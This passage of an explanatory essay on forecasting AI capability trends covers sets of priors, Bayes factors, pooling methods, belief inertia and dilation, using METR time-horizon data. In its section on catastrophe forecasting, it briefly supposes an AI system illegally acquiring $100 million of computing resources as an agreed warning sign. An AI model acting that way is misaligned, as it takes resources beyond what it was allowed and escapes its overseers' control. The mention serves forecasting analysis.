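| C against P0, one doubling in four months, error of 0.5 doublings | 7.4 | 1.85 to 22 | C |
| C against P0, same reading, error of 0.5 to 0.69 doublings | 2.9 to 7.4 | 0.72 to 22 | none |
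| C against P1, one year on trend, hazard of 0.3 | 1.35 at most | 0.34 to 4.05 | none |

In the top row, the sceptic goes from thinking P0 four times as probable as C to thinking C nearly twice as probable as P0. Her odds and the enthusiast's still differ by a factor of 12, but both now favour C and disagree only about how confident to be. In the bottom row, neither changes which hypothesis they favour.

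With these bounds, a Bayes factor above 4 always decides the comparison in favor of C, and one below 1/3 always decides it against C. A reading of exactly one doubling gives a factor above 4 only if the measurement error is below 0.60 doublings, which is true for one defensible estimate of that error (0.5) but not the other (0.69). Measurement quality is therefore the main obstacle to deciding between C and P0. Better measurement would not help much in deciding between C and P1, because at a hazard of 0.3 per year, the factor for C against P1 cannot reach 4 until the trend has continued for 4.6 years, and C covers only two.

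The rule combines every prior with every Bayes factor, which may be too cautious. Suppose the sceptic assumes an error of 0.5 doublings and the enthusiast assumes 0.69. Their posterior ratios are 1.85 and 8.7, so both favour C, even though the rule's interval, from 0.72 to 22, contains 1. The low end combines the sceptic's prior with the enthusiast's error, and is worth keeping only if someone could reasonably hold both views.

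When there is no verdict, the share of the range that falls on each side depends on the scale, as with the cube factory. With a factor of 2.9, P0 stays ahead only for prior ratios below about 0.34. These make up 3% of the range from 1/4 to 3 when measured in ratios, 10% in probabilities and 13% in logarithms. The forecasters have no agreed weights with which to choose a scale.

### Break-even priors and reverse-Bayes

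If the forecasters don't agree even on bounds, an analyst can report the break-even prior ratio, at which the posterior ratio is 1. This ratio equals 1 divided by the Bayes factor, and readers can compare it with their own prior ratio. For C against P0, it is 0.135 if the Bayes factor is 7.4 and 0.34 if the Bayes factor is 2.9. For C against P1, where the Bayes factor is 1.35, it is 0.74. If C and P0 are the only possibilities, a break-even ratio of 0.135 means that anyone who gave C more than a 12% chance beforehand should now think it more probable than P0.

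Statisticians call this method reverse-Bayes. *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (Held, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) traces it to I. J. Good, who applied it in 1950 to extra-sensory perception (ESP), where believers and sceptics could not be expected to agree on a prior. In Good's example, a person tries to guess random digits from 0 to 9. If ESP exists, every guess is right, and otherwise each has a one in ten chance, so *n* correct guesses in a row give a Bayes factor of 10ⁿ in favour of ESP. After three correct guesses, the break-even prior ratio of ESP to chance is one in a thousand. After twenty it is 10⁻²⁰, and anyone who still thinks chance is the better explanation has to defend a prior ratio below that.

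Good also did this with imaginary results. Suppose a supporter of P0 says she would give C and P0 even odds if the horizon grew by two doublings in the next eight months. With an error of 0.69 doublings, that result would have a Bayes factor of about 67 for C against P0, so her prior ratio is about 1/67. With an error of 0.5 doublings, the factor is about 3,000 and her prior ratio is about 1/3,000. Both ratios are far below the agreed lower bound of 1/4, so either she hasn't thought through what her statement implies or the bounds exclude her actual opinion.

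Some statisticians object that working backwards is cheating, because it lets people choose whatever prior gives the answer they want. Held and colleagues reply that people can avoid this by checking the required prior against existing knowledge. The objection is weak against a reported break-even ratio, because nobody has to believe that ratio. It would apply to an analyst who calculated a break-even ratio of 0.135 and then set the lower bound of the "reasonable" range at 0.14.

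Held and colleagues extend the method to effects of unknown size. They apply it to the RECOVERY trial, which found that corticosteroids reduced deaths among hospital patients with COVID-19, and calculate how sceptical a person would have to be for the 95% posterior interval to still include no effect. Someone with good outside evidence against reductions of more than about 16% in the odds of death could remain unconvinced.

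The same calculation applies to a measured growth of one doubling with an error of 0.5 doublings. From the measurement alone, the 95% interval for the growth runs from 0.02 to 1.98 doublings, which barely excludes zero. With a prior centred on zero growth, the posterior interval excludes zero only if the prior's own 95% range extends beyond 4.8 doublings in each direction. That is a 28-fold change in four months, and hardly any sceptic considers changes that large. So by this standard the reading would not persuade a sceptic that the horizon had grown at all.

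Yet the same reading favours C over P0 by a factor of 7.4, because C predicted exactly one doubling. The factor would be smaller for the vaguer hypothesis that the horizon is growing at some unknown rate.

### The catch-all and absolute probabilities

Good's example leaves out the possibility of a trick, which most people would suspect after twenty correct guesses. A trick predicts the result as well as ESP does. The comparison between ESP and chance is still correct, but it doesn't establish how probable ESP is.

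The same is true of C and P0, whose ratio doesn't depend on the catch-all. To convert that ratio into probabilities, though, forecasters have to divide each term by the sum of all the terms, as *odds technical explanation*, a page on the forum LessWrong, describes, and the sum has to include every alternative. If C, P0 and the catch-all are the only possibilities, *R* is the posterior ratio of C to P0, and *K* is the catch-all's posterior probability, then

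$$P(C|D) = (1-K)\,\frac{R}{1+R}$$

At the low end of the range for C, *R* is 1.85 and the fraction *R*/(1 + *R*) is 65%. If up to 30% of the posterior probability may be in the catch-all, C's probability can fall to 0.7 × 65%, or about 45%. With *R* at 22 and nothing in the catch-all, it is 96%. C is therefore more probable than P0 under every admissible prior, but its probability may be below 50%.

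Adding P1 greatly lowers the minimum probability of C. Suppose the prior ratio of C to P1 also runs from 1/4 to 3. Four months on trend can favour C over P1 by a factor of at most 1.11. In the worst case for C, with that factor and 30% in the catch-all, P1 has 49%, C has 14% and P0 has 7%. C is then improbable, even though it is still almost twice as probable as P0.

These figures cap the catch-all's posterior probability at 30%. A forecaster who gives it a prior of 30% can't assume that its probability will stay there. She can't calculate the change, because nobody has specified what the catch-all predicts, but she can bound it. If the reading is exactly on trend and the measurement error is the same for all hypotheses, no hypothesis can give the reading a higher likelihood than C does, so the catch-all's likelihood lies between zero and C's.

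Suppose she gives the catch-all 30%, C 14% and P0 56%, which keeps the sceptic's ratio of 1/4. The reading then multiplies the odds of C against P0 by 7.4. If the reading had zero probability under the catch-all, C rises to 65%. If it was as probable under the catch-all as under C, C rises to 27% and the catch-all to 58%. The second case is plausible because the catch-all includes growth slightly faster or slower than C's, which would look about the same after four months.

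### Classes of priors in robust Bayesian statistics

Statisticians have studied sets of priors for decades, mostly for problems with many possible values rather than two or three hypotheses. Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines the subject as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. Lavine's *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics* (1987) quotes a demanding standard from Berger, that an answer is good only if every reasonable prior and model would give approximately the same one. A verdict doesn't require such close agreement, because the sceptic's 1.85 and the enthusiast's 22 only have to be on the same side of 1.

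The interval rule is a simple case of a method that DeRobertis and Hartigan (1981), in *Bayesian Inference Using Intervals of Measures*, worked out for any number of hypotheses. They give each set of hypotheses *A* a weight *Q*(*A*) that can lie anywhere between two bounds:

$$L(A) \le Q(A) \le U(A)$$

The weights don't have to add up to one. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's bounds by its likelihood, and the result is another interval of the same kind, so a forecaster never has to update the priors one by one. Since only relative weights matter, the bounds on the weights amount to bounds on prior ratios, and statisticians now call this a density ratio class. Wang, Evans and Nott (2025), in *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference*, give the range of probabilities for any event *E*:

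$$\underline{P}(E)=\frac{L(E)}{L(E)+U(\text{not }E)}, \qquad \overline{P}(E)=\frac{U(E)}{U(E)+L(\text{not }E)}$$

We can apply this to C, P0 and P1 by setting C's weight at 1 and leaving out the catch-all. If C's prior ratio to each plateau hypothesis is between 1/4 and 3, each plateau hypothesis has a weight between 1/3 and 4. C's prior probability then ranges from 1/(1 + 8), or 11%, to 1/(1 + 2/3), or 60%. After four months on trend, P0's bounds shrink by a factor of 7.4 and P1's by a factor of at most 1.11. With those factors, C's probability ranges from 19% to 74%.

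The bounds also let P0 be anywhere from a twelfth to twelve times as probable as P1, although nobody specified that range. If the forecasters think it is too wide, they need a separate bound on the ratio of P0's probability to P1's.

A forecaster could merge P0 and P1 into a single hypothesis, "plateau", with a weight between 2/3 and 8, without changing C's range. Wang and colleagues cite a 1992 proof by Larry Wasserman that density ratio classes are the only classes that keep their form under both updating and this kind of merging.

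Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, start instead from a single prior that the forecaster doesn't fully trust. Every prior in their class has the form

$$\pi = (1-\varepsilon)\,\pi_0 + \varepsilon q$$

where π₀ is the forecaster's own prior, *q* is a "contamination", and ε is the amount of error she considers possible. For C against P0 alone, a prior ratio from 1/4 to 3 means a probability of C from 20% to 75%. That is the same set as a base prior of 44% for C with an ε of 0.55. A forecaster who would never admit to more than 10% contamination should find a range that wide too generous.

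For an unknown ceiling, the choice of class of priors can change the conclusion. In the earlier example with ceilings spread evenly over 30 doublings, a level one doubling above the start favoured P0 by a factor of about 3.3. With 10% contamination of any shape, a forecaster may put the whole 10% on a ceiling at exactly one doubling. The factor in favour of P0 then ranges from 3.7 down to roughly 1, so the evidence for P0 can vanish.

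A density ratio class is harder to exploit. If the relative probability of any two ceilings can differ from its value under the even spread by at most a factor of two, the Bayes factor can at most double or halve, so it still favours P0 by a factor of at least 1.6. *Fuzzy sets in nonparametric Bayes regression* (2008) checks its own Bayes factor over a class of this type. Such a check can supply the bounds *l* and *u* in the interval rule.

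Putting 10% on exactly the level METR measured looks like choosing the prior after seeing the data. Berger and Berliner also consider contaminations that leave the whole prior with a single peak, and Sivaganesan and Berger calculated posterior ranges for single-peaked contaminations. These restrictions exclude some contrived priors, but they require the forecaster to know something about the shape of her uncertainty.

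Without enough restrictions, the ranges can become useless. Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, argue that learning and robustness partly conflict. A tight limit on how probable the data may be makes the conclusions stable but prevents learning, and relaxing it lets tiny changes in the assumptions change the posterior greatly. The comparison of C with P0 avoids this problem because both likelihoods are fixed and the prior ratio can't approach zero or infinity. The problem could still arise for hypotheses with many unknowns, such as P1 with a freely chosen distribution of dates.

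It helps to know how quickly the range of possible conclusions widens as the bounds on the prior are loosened. Lavine considered trials with an unknown success rate and a flat prior. After five successes and five failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 50%. If the prior density may lie anywhere from half to twice the flat one, that chance could be as high as 58%. If it may lie anywhere from a tenth to ten times the flat one, the chance could be as high as 72%. When people can't agree on one pair of bounds, Lavine suggests examining the results for several.

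Lavine also shows that the prior that looks most optimistic may not give the highest forecast. Suppose a success rate is 10% with probability 0.8, 80% with probability 0.1 and 90% with probability 0.1. After one failure, the chance of success on the next trial is 12.9%. Moving all the probability from 80% to 90% looks more optimistic but lowers the forecast to 12.2%, because a failure is stronger evidence against a 90% success rate than against an 80% one. Checking the two ends of the prior range is enough for the ratio of two fixed hypotheses, but it may not be enough for a forecast that averages over many possible ceilings or dates.

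### Averaging the priors

The sceptic and the enthusiast could merge their priors into one instead of keeping a range. Linear pooling averages their probabilities. Logarithmic pooling averages the logarithms of their odds, so with two hypotheses and equal weight on each person, it gives the geometric mean of their prior ratios.

Suppose that C and P1 are the only possibilities and that the Bayes factor is 1.35. The two prior ratios of 1/4 and 3 give these pooled posterior ratios:

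| Method | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.22 | 1.11 |
| Logarithmic | 1.17 | 1.17 |

With linear pooling, the prior probabilities of 20% and 75% average to 47.5%, a ratio of 0.90, and updating raises the ratio to 1.22. If the two update separately first, their probabilities become 25% and 80%, which average to 52.7%, a ratio of 1.11. The order of pooling and updating can even change which hypothesis is more probable. With a factor of 1.15, pooling first gives a ratio of 1.04, while pooling last gives slightly less than 1.

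A pooling method is "externally Bayesian" if pooling before updating on the evidence gives the same result as pooling after. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) credits this requirement to Albert Madansky. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) cites a proof that, among methods that pool each hypothesis separately and then rescale the total to one, only logarithmic pooling with weights that add up to one has this property.

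With linear pooling, the result depends on whether the group pools or updates first, because only pooling first takes account of who predicted the data better. The enthusiast gave the data a higher probability than the sceptic did, by a ratio of 1.26 to 1.07, so pooling first and then updating raises the enthusiast's weight from 50% to 54%. Averaging the posteriors equally ignores this difference. Logarithmic pooling gives the same result in either order, which seems a strong argument for it, but a group that wants to learn whose predictions are better might prefer a method that changes the weights.

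With logarithmic pooling, a hypothesis's probability can depend on how the alternatives are divided. Suppose two forecasters both give C 40% and a plateau 60%. One divides the 60% into 50% for P0 and 10% for P1, and the other does the reverse. Pooling C against "plateau" gives C 40%, but pooling the three hypotheses separately gives it 47%. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that no formula can avoid both this problem and dependence on the order of updating. It also cites critics who think such tests are misguided, since a pooled distribution isn't any single person's belief and needn't behave like one.

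Under linear pooling, including the catch-all can change which hypothesis is ahead. Suppose the sceptic gives C 10%, P1 40% and the catch-all 50%, while the enthusiast gives them 60%, 20% and 20%. Their ratios of C to P1 are still 1/4 and 3. The averages are 35% for C and 30% for P1, so C is ahead. If both first drop the catch-all and rescale, the averages are 47.5% and 52.5%, so P1 is ahead. Logarithmic pooling gives a ratio of 0.87 either way. *Composite Bayesian inference* shows that, under this method, removing a hypothesis doesn't change the pooled ratios of the others.

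The other advantage of logarithmic pooling is that forecasters get the same result whether they pool before or after updating. As *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding* (2016) points out, this holds only if they share a likelihood. If the sceptic's Bayes factor for C against P0 is 2.9 and the enthusiast's is 7.4, pooling their posteriors implies a factor of 4.6, which neither of them accepts.

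The usual interpretation of logarithmic pooling doesn't fit this dispute well either. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes the pooled forecast as that of a hypothetical expert whose evidence has the average strength of everyone's evidence. This assumes that the experts began with a common prior and saw different evidence, but in this dispute they disagree about the prior and have seen the same evidence. A better reason to use logarithmic pooling is that it did very well on real-world data in studies that *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) cites, though it has hardly any track record on long-range AGI forecasts.

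Bickel (2016), in *Reporting Bayes factors or probabilities to decision makers of unknown loss functions*, gives a different justification, for a scientist who has to report one number without knowing how others will use it. If an opponent can later choose whichever odds in the range make the report look worst, the safest choice is the geometric mean of the two ends. If wrongly leading someone to act on the first hypothesis is κ times as bad as the opposite mistake, the number becomes

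$$\left(a^{\kappa}\, b\right)^{1/(\kappa+1)}$$

where *a* and *b* are now the ends of the posterior range. For C against P1, with ends of 0.34 and 4.05, this gives 1.17 when κ is 1 and 0.77 when κ is 2. A moderate amount of caution therefore changes which hypothesis seems more probable. For C against P0, with ends of 1.85 and 22, no value of κ can do that, because every number in the range is above 1.

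Reporting only the average hides this difference. The sceptic and the enthusiast have a pooled ratio of 1.17 for C against P1, but they still disagree about which hypothesis is more probable. Two forecasters who both started at 0.87 would have the same pooled ratio, and both would have switched to C.

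## What new evidence does to a set of priors

The sceptic and the enthusiast can treat every prior ratio between theirs as one set instead of averaging their priors. When evidence arrives, the forecaster applies Bayes' rule to each prior in the set separately and reports the range of probabilities that the updated priors give. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares the set to a committee, an image it traces to the philosophers James Joyce and Adam Elga. Each member has a definite opinion about everything, and on the usual reading the forecaster definitely believes only what all the members believe.

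The committee's probabilities for continued scaling (C), against a plateau that has already begun (P0), start between 20% and 75%. A reading with a Bayes factor of 7.4 moves them to between 65% and 96%, and a second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength moves them to between 93% and 99%. The highest odds are still 12 times the lowest, so the range of probabilities narrows only because both ends are approaching 100%. If the committee had started between 5% and 20%, the first reading would have widened the range, to between 28% and 65%.

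### Merging of opinions

In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two people with different priors will eventually make the same forecasts if their priors meet a certain condition. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* states it for two probability distributions, *P* and *Q*, over an endless stream of data. *Q* is absolutely continuous with respect to *P* if every event that has probability zero under *P* also has probability zero under *Q*. In that case, with probability 1 according to *Q*,

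$$\sup_A \left|P(A|x_1,\dots,x_n) - Q(A|x_1,\dots,x_n)\right| \to 0$$

where *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the data so far and *A* ranges over all events in the future of the stream. The largest disagreement about anything still to come shrinks to nothing. If the condition holds in both directions, both people are certain in advance that they will come to agree. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, put the two-way condition more simply: the two people agree on which events are possible.

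Absolute continuity is stricter than it sounds, because it also applies to events that depend on the entire infinite sequence of observations. Suppose one person is certain that a coin lands heads 50% of the time and another is certain that it is 60%. Both think any finite run of heads and tails is possible. But the first gives probability zero to a long-run share of 60% and the second gives it probability one, so they will keep forecasting 50% and 60% however many tosses they see. *Compatible Measures and Merging* describes a weaker kind of merging, which covers only predictions about the near future and can happen in many cases without absolute continuity, but these two people's forecasts would not merge even in that sense.

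The sceptic and the enthusiast meet the condition in both directions, because both give C and its rival some probability and they agree about what each hypothesis predicts. Someone who gives a plateau zero probability meets it in only one direction. She is certain that the others will come to agree with her, but they aren't certain that she will come to agree with them.

The theorem doesn't give a date by which the probabilities will converge. Stewart and Nielsen note in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities* that Bayesians often cite such results when critics call their priors too subjective. But a forecaster usually needs an answer long before the limit. On-trend data is weak evidence against a later plateau (P1), so at a hazard of 0.3 per year, the sceptic and the enthusiast would need at least 14 years of uninterrupted growth before their probabilities of C came within five percentage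 points of each other. C would also have to cover those 14 years, but it covers only two.

The theorem also applies to only two priors at a time. In an infinite set of priors, every pair can be converging even though, at any given date, some priors have hardly moved.

### Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model

The statistician Peter Walley found a set of priors that starts out knowing nothing and still learns at a definite speed. It applies to repeated trials with a fixed but unknown success rate. Suppose each trial is a four-month period, and a success means that the time horizon grew on trend. After *y* successes in *n* periods, a standard prior (a beta distribution with parameters α and β) gives the next period a chance of success of

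$$\frac{\alpha + y}{\alpha + \beta + n}$$

so α and β act like imaginary successes and failures from before the record began. Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model fixes their sum at a number *s* and lets α take every value between 0 and *s*. The range for the next period is then

$$\frac{y}{n+s} \;\le\; P(\text{success}) \;\le\; \frac{y+s}{n+s}$$

With *s* = 2 and ten on-trend periods out of ten, the range is 10/12 to 12/12, or 83% to 100%. Laplace's rule, which Davidson used as a starting point, sets both α and β to 1 and gives 11/12, the middle of the range. The ten periods are hypothetical, though the fast growth since April 2024 has lasted about eight periods so far.

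| On-trend periods | Range for the next period |
|---|---|
| 0 of 0 | 0% to 100% |
| 1 of 1 | 33% to 100% |
| 5 of 5 | 71% to 100% |
| 10 of 10 | 83% to 100% |
| 10 of 11 | 77% to 92% |
| 30 of 30 | 94% to 100% |

The width is *s*/(*n* + *s*), whatever the results were. Someone has to choose *s*, and a larger value makes the range narrow more slowly as results come in. The range is much wider for longer forecasts. After ten successes, the chance that the next six periods (two years) are all on trend is anywhere from 40% to 100%.

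The model suits events that repeat under similar conditions, such as faults in parts from the same machine. It fits a plateau badly because it ignores the order of the results. Suppose the horizon grows on trend for ten periods and then stays flat for two. The model gives a range of 71% to 86% for growth in the next period, the same range it would give if the two flat periods had come first. Anyone who considers a plateau plausible would treat those two histories very differently. A plateau happens once and then affects every later period, so the record contains either one example of it or none. The model is more useful for a question such as how often METR's next reading falls within a factor of two of the trend, provided the trend holds.

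### Belief inertia

With Walley's model, a forecaster who starts out completely ignorant about the next period can learn from evidence, but a forecaster who is completely ignorant about which of two hypotheses is true cannot learn this way. If the prior ratio of C to P0 may be anything from zero to infinity, multiplying it by the Bayes factor of 7.4 still gives anything from zero to infinity. A posterior ratio of 1/100, for instance, is still possible because the set includes a prior ratio of 1/740. The same would be true of any finite Bayes factor, even a billion. Philosophers call this belief inertia.

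Walley knew about the problem in 1991 and wasn't troubled by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his view that completely uninformative priors are trivial models of little practical use, while priors close to them can lead to reasonable conclusions. How close they can be depends on the evidence. If the prior ratios run from 1/1,000 to 1,000, a Bayes factor above 1,000 in favour of C makes it more probable than its rival under every prior in the set. A year on trend gives a factor of about 800 against P0, even after allowing for worthless readings, so a little more evidence would be enough. Against P1, with a hazard of 0.3 per year, it would take at least 23 years on trend.

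Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, shows that it is hard to avoid belief inertia, where new evidence fails to narrow the range of probabilities. In the standard example, a forecaster who admits every prior over a coin's unknown bias starts with a probability of heads anywhere between 0 and 1. After 500 heads in 1,000 flips, her range is still 0 to 1, although the coin is obviously close to fair. Joyce accepts this result, arguing that someone who knows nothing about the bias also knows nothing about how the flips should change her mind.

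Joyce also describes a possible solution, which he doesn't endorse. The forecaster could drop priors that rule out whole ranges of biases, and require the initial probability of heads to lie between, say, 5% and 95%. Vallinder proves that this doesn't work. For example, a beta prior with α = 13,000 and β = 1,000 is allowed, because it rules out no range of biases and its initial probability of heads is 93%. After 500 heads in 1,000 flips, that probability is still 13,500/15,000, or 90%, because the prior has the weight of 14,000 earlier flips. For any amount of data, the set contains priors with enough weight to hardly change, so its range of probabilities for heads never becomes narrower than 5% to 95%, even though each prior would eventually converge on the true bias.

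Walley's model excludes such priors by fixing α + β at *s*. With *s* = 2, the same thousand flips give a range of 49.9% to 50.1%. Vallinder suggests that limiting the ratio of α to β would also make learning possible, but this seems to be a mistake, because the limit has to be on how much imaginary data a prior contains. A ratio limit of 20 to 1 in either direction still admits the prior with 13,000 and 1,000, and others that evidence shifts even less.

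Vallinder mainly argues against the idea that a set should contain every prior compatible with the evidence. Before the forecaster has any evidence, nearly every prior qualifies, so she starts with a range of 0 to 1 for almost every claim. She then keeps that range for every claim that her evidence doesn't logically prove or refute. She can avoid this by excluding some priors, but then she goes beyond her evidence, and she used a set to avoid doing that. Vallinder concludes that defenders of imprecise probability should either admit that the choice of set is largely subjective or add something to the theory, such as weights on the priors that change as evidence comes in.

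Changing the update rule can also break the inertia. One proposal discards priors that gave the new evidence too low a probability. Suppose a forecaster starts with every probability of C from 0 to 1, sees one full doubling, and discards each prior that gave this reading less than half the probability that the best prior gave it. Only priors above 42% for C survive, and after updating they range from 84% to 100%. If she discards only those below a tenth of the best, all the priors survive and the range is still 0 to 1. The result therefore depends on the threshold, and she has no more evidence for one threshold than for another. Vallinder adds that with a fixed threshold, the order in which evidence arrives can affect the conclusion, and the set of priors can end up empty.

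Other philosophers think inertia affects fewer cases. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that it doesn't affect a large class of imprecise beliefs. In *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences* (2020), the philosopher Sarah Moss (not the Moss who re-analysed METR's data) proposes constraints on the set of priors as a whole instead of on each prior in it. *Evidentialism, inertia, and imprecise probability* defends an older system by Henry Kyburg, in which updating by Bayes' rule is only a special case, and finds that this system avoids inertia in a very broad range of circumstances.

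None of this helps someone who wants to compare C with P0 by Bayes' rule but refuses to exclude any prior ratio. A reading can affect the comparison only because the prior ratio has limits of 1/4 and 3, and those limits cannot come from the readings.

### Dilation

Evidence can also widen a range. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman studied this effect, called dilation, in 1993, and the philosopher Roger White later illustrated it with a coin flip. Suppose you know nothing about a claim *X*. White takes a fair coin, writes whichever of "*X*" and "not *X*" is true on the heads side and the other on the tails side, and covers the markings that show which side is which. He flips the coin in front of you, and it lands with "*X*" facing up. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

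Before the flip the answer was exactly 1/2. Let *x* be the probability that a member of your committee gives to *X*. The coin shows both heads and "*X*" if it lands heads and *X* is true, which has probability *x*/2. It shows tails and "*X*" if it lands tails and *X* is false, which has probability (1 − *x*)/2. Therefore

$$P(\text{heads}\,|\,\text{"}X\text{" up}) = \frac{x/2}{x/2 + (1-x)/2} = x$$

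Your set of priors includes every *x* from 0 to 1, so your probability of heads has widened from exactly 1/2 to that whole interval. If the coin had landed with "not *X*" up, the probability of heads would be 1 − *x*, which also ranges from 0 to 1.

White objects that when you have no idea whether *X* is true, the side facing up seems irrelevant to whether the coin landed heads. He also argues that dilation violates Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which says your present probability should match the one you expect to have later. You know before the coin lands that you will end up with a range of 0 to 1 whatever happens, so the principle seems to require you to have that range already, even though the coin is fair and 1/2 is clearly the right probability for heads.

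Joyce and others reply that the two outcomes lead to the same range but not to the same set of beliefs. A committee member who gives *X* a probability of 0.9 will give heads 0.9 if "*X*" comes up and 0.1 if "not *X*" does. The two outcomes are equally likely, so she expects an average of 0.5, which is her present probability. Every member obeys the Reflection Principle, and the violation appears only when someone looks at the range without tracking who holds which view. The side facing up is also relevant to heads for every member except the one with *x* = 0.5.

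This answers the complaint about irrelevance well, but it may not save the Reflection Principle. Topey, in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, argues that combining Joyce's account with the principle still leads to inconsistent beliefs, so defenders of the account must reject the principle or accept a precise answer in White's case. Lingamneni (2014), in *A frequentist analysis of White's Coin Puzzle*, thinks instead that the puzzle favours suspending judgment. Dilation also has a practical drawback. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information has a positive expected value for someone with a single prior, but dilation partly undermines this result for sets of priors.

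A capability reading can have a similar effect when forecasters disagree about which hypothesis it supports. Suppose everyone gives C and P0 even odds, and METR then replaces its task suite. The new suite might read half a doubling too high or too low, and nobody has grounds for weighting one error over the other. If METR reports growth of half a doubling, the true growth was either zero or one doubling, apart from the usual noise. With σ = 0.5, the Bayes factor is 7.4 in favour of P0 if it was zero, and 7.4 in favour of C if it was one. The probability of C goes from exactly 50% to anywhere between 12% and 88%.

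White's coin widens the range around 50% however it lands, but the new suite wouldn't do so for every result. Reported growth of 1.5 doublings, for example, would raise the probability of C to at least 88%. An error of half a doubling is realistic, given how much METR's estimates changed when it switched suites in January. METR can reduce this error by running the same models on both suites.

### Catastrophes without a canonical probability

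*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 essay, argues that for some events more evidence won't bring forecasters' estimates any closer together. It calls a probability canonical if it stays about the same across all reasonable scientific frameworks, given the available evidence. It argues that the chance of an AI catastrophe is not canonical, unlike the chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity. Asteroid forecasts use routine measurements of orbits and models that everyone accepts.

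The main reason new evidence can leave a dispute over priors unresolved is what the essay calls evidential screening. One causal model predicts that AI development ends in disaster and another predicts that it goes well, but both predict the history so far about equally well. The Bayes factor between them is then about 1, and another uneventful year leaves each forecaster with the prior they started with. The essay illustrates the two outlooks with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has compared building advanced AI to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who replied with a parable about an incoming asteroid.

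According to the essay, averaging over many models may not produce a moderate number, because a framework determines which explanations count as simple and so changes the weight of whole groups of models at once. In an invented example, the average chance of catastrophe is 80% across high-risk models and 5% across low-risk models. A framework that makes the high-risk group eight times as probable as the low-risk group gives an overall chance of 72%. A framework that reverses those weights gives 13%.

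Evidence that does affect the forecasts can push them apart. Suppose a new AI system finds many unknown security flaws in software. Someone who worries that AI capabilities are advancing faster than our ability to control them will think the risk has gone up, while someone who expects a scare to lead to regulation may think it has gone down. The essay models the gap between their forecasts as a random walk. If the gap is ten steps wide and 40% of observations widen it by a step while the rest narrow it by a step, closing it takes 50 observations on average. If 49% widen it, the average rises to 500. If more than half widen it, the gap tends to grow.

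One reader objected with a different example. Suppose intelligent aliens on an Earth-sized planet see a moon-sized meteor heading straight for them. They know enough physics to work out what will happen, even though nothing has ever hit their planet. The reader thinks AI is similar, because people who argue about it rely on claims about algorithms, economics and politics, and the everyday world provides evidence about all three. In the reader's view, an ideal reasoner could use that evidence to overwhelm any prior.

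The author answers that the meteor is a new event with a known mechanism, whereas people disagree about the mechanism of an AI catastrophe. Evidence matters here only if one model predicts it better than the other, however much of it there is. The author grants that rival models may at first predict some things with different accuracy, but replies that models are modular, so a forecaster can replace the part that failed and keep the part about catastrophe.

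The essay is right about discriminating evidence, but its mathematics assumes screening, and it doesn't show that the actual models in this debate are screened. Also, if a forecaster wrote down her likelihoods beforehand and then replaces a part of her model that failed, the failure still counts against the original model, and the repaired version gets no credit for predicting what she already knew. This objection is strongest where people commit to predictions in advance, which participants in the debate about catastrophe rarely do.

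*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* proposes that rival forecasters agree in advance on an event that must come before a catastrophe, such as an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million of computing resources. They also have to agree on whether observing the event, or not observing it, should raise or lower the probability of catastrophe. Otherwise they may interpret it as differently as they interpret the security flaws.

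### Screening and capability trends

The argument doesn't apply to C and P0, which predict different readings within months. C and P1 are closer to the essay's case, because they make the same predictions until the plateau starts. But the screening ends once the plateau starts, and forecasters can then change their plans. When models disagree about a catastrophe, the first observation that distinguishes them may be the catastrophe itself.

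The essay also argues that nobody can define an event such as "the permanent loss of humanity's potential" precisely enough to calculate its probability, since no finite stretch of history shows that a loss is permanent. The same would be true of a permanent plateau, because growth could always resume later. C, P0 and P1 avoid this problem because they are about a measured quantity up to the end of 2028.

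Screening is a more serious problem for explanations of the trend. Suppose one forecaster thinks AI systems are getting better at work in general, and another thinks they are getting better only at work that a machine can mark. Both expect rising horizons on a suite of tasks that a program can check, so years of results from such a suite would not have distinguished between their views. The longer and more open-ended tasks that METR added in November can distinguish between them. If the two forecasters had agreed beforehand what results each view predicted on those tasks, the tasks would have served the same purpose as the essay's agreed precursors.

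The trend's consequences for society are even harder to settle. In the pilot study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about extreme events when both groups assumed the same acceleration. A capability measurement that resolved their disagreement about acceleration would therefore probably not have made their forecasts of those events converge.

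## When a range of priors is justified

Every conclusion about continued scaling (C) and its rivals has depended on the limits set for the prior ratio, such as 1/4 and 3, which no capability reading can supply. A forecaster who uses a range therefore has to explain why she doesn't give a single number and why her range isn't wider.

Sometimes the evidence clearly supports a single probability. *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) describes a biased coin that has landed heads in 83% of thousands of tosses, with no pattern in the results. The probability of heads on the next toss is 83%, and giving a range from 60% to 95% would discard information. AI forecasters have no comparable record of earlier AI trends, only a few loosely similar cases and several arguments that point in different directions.

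### The arbitrariness argument

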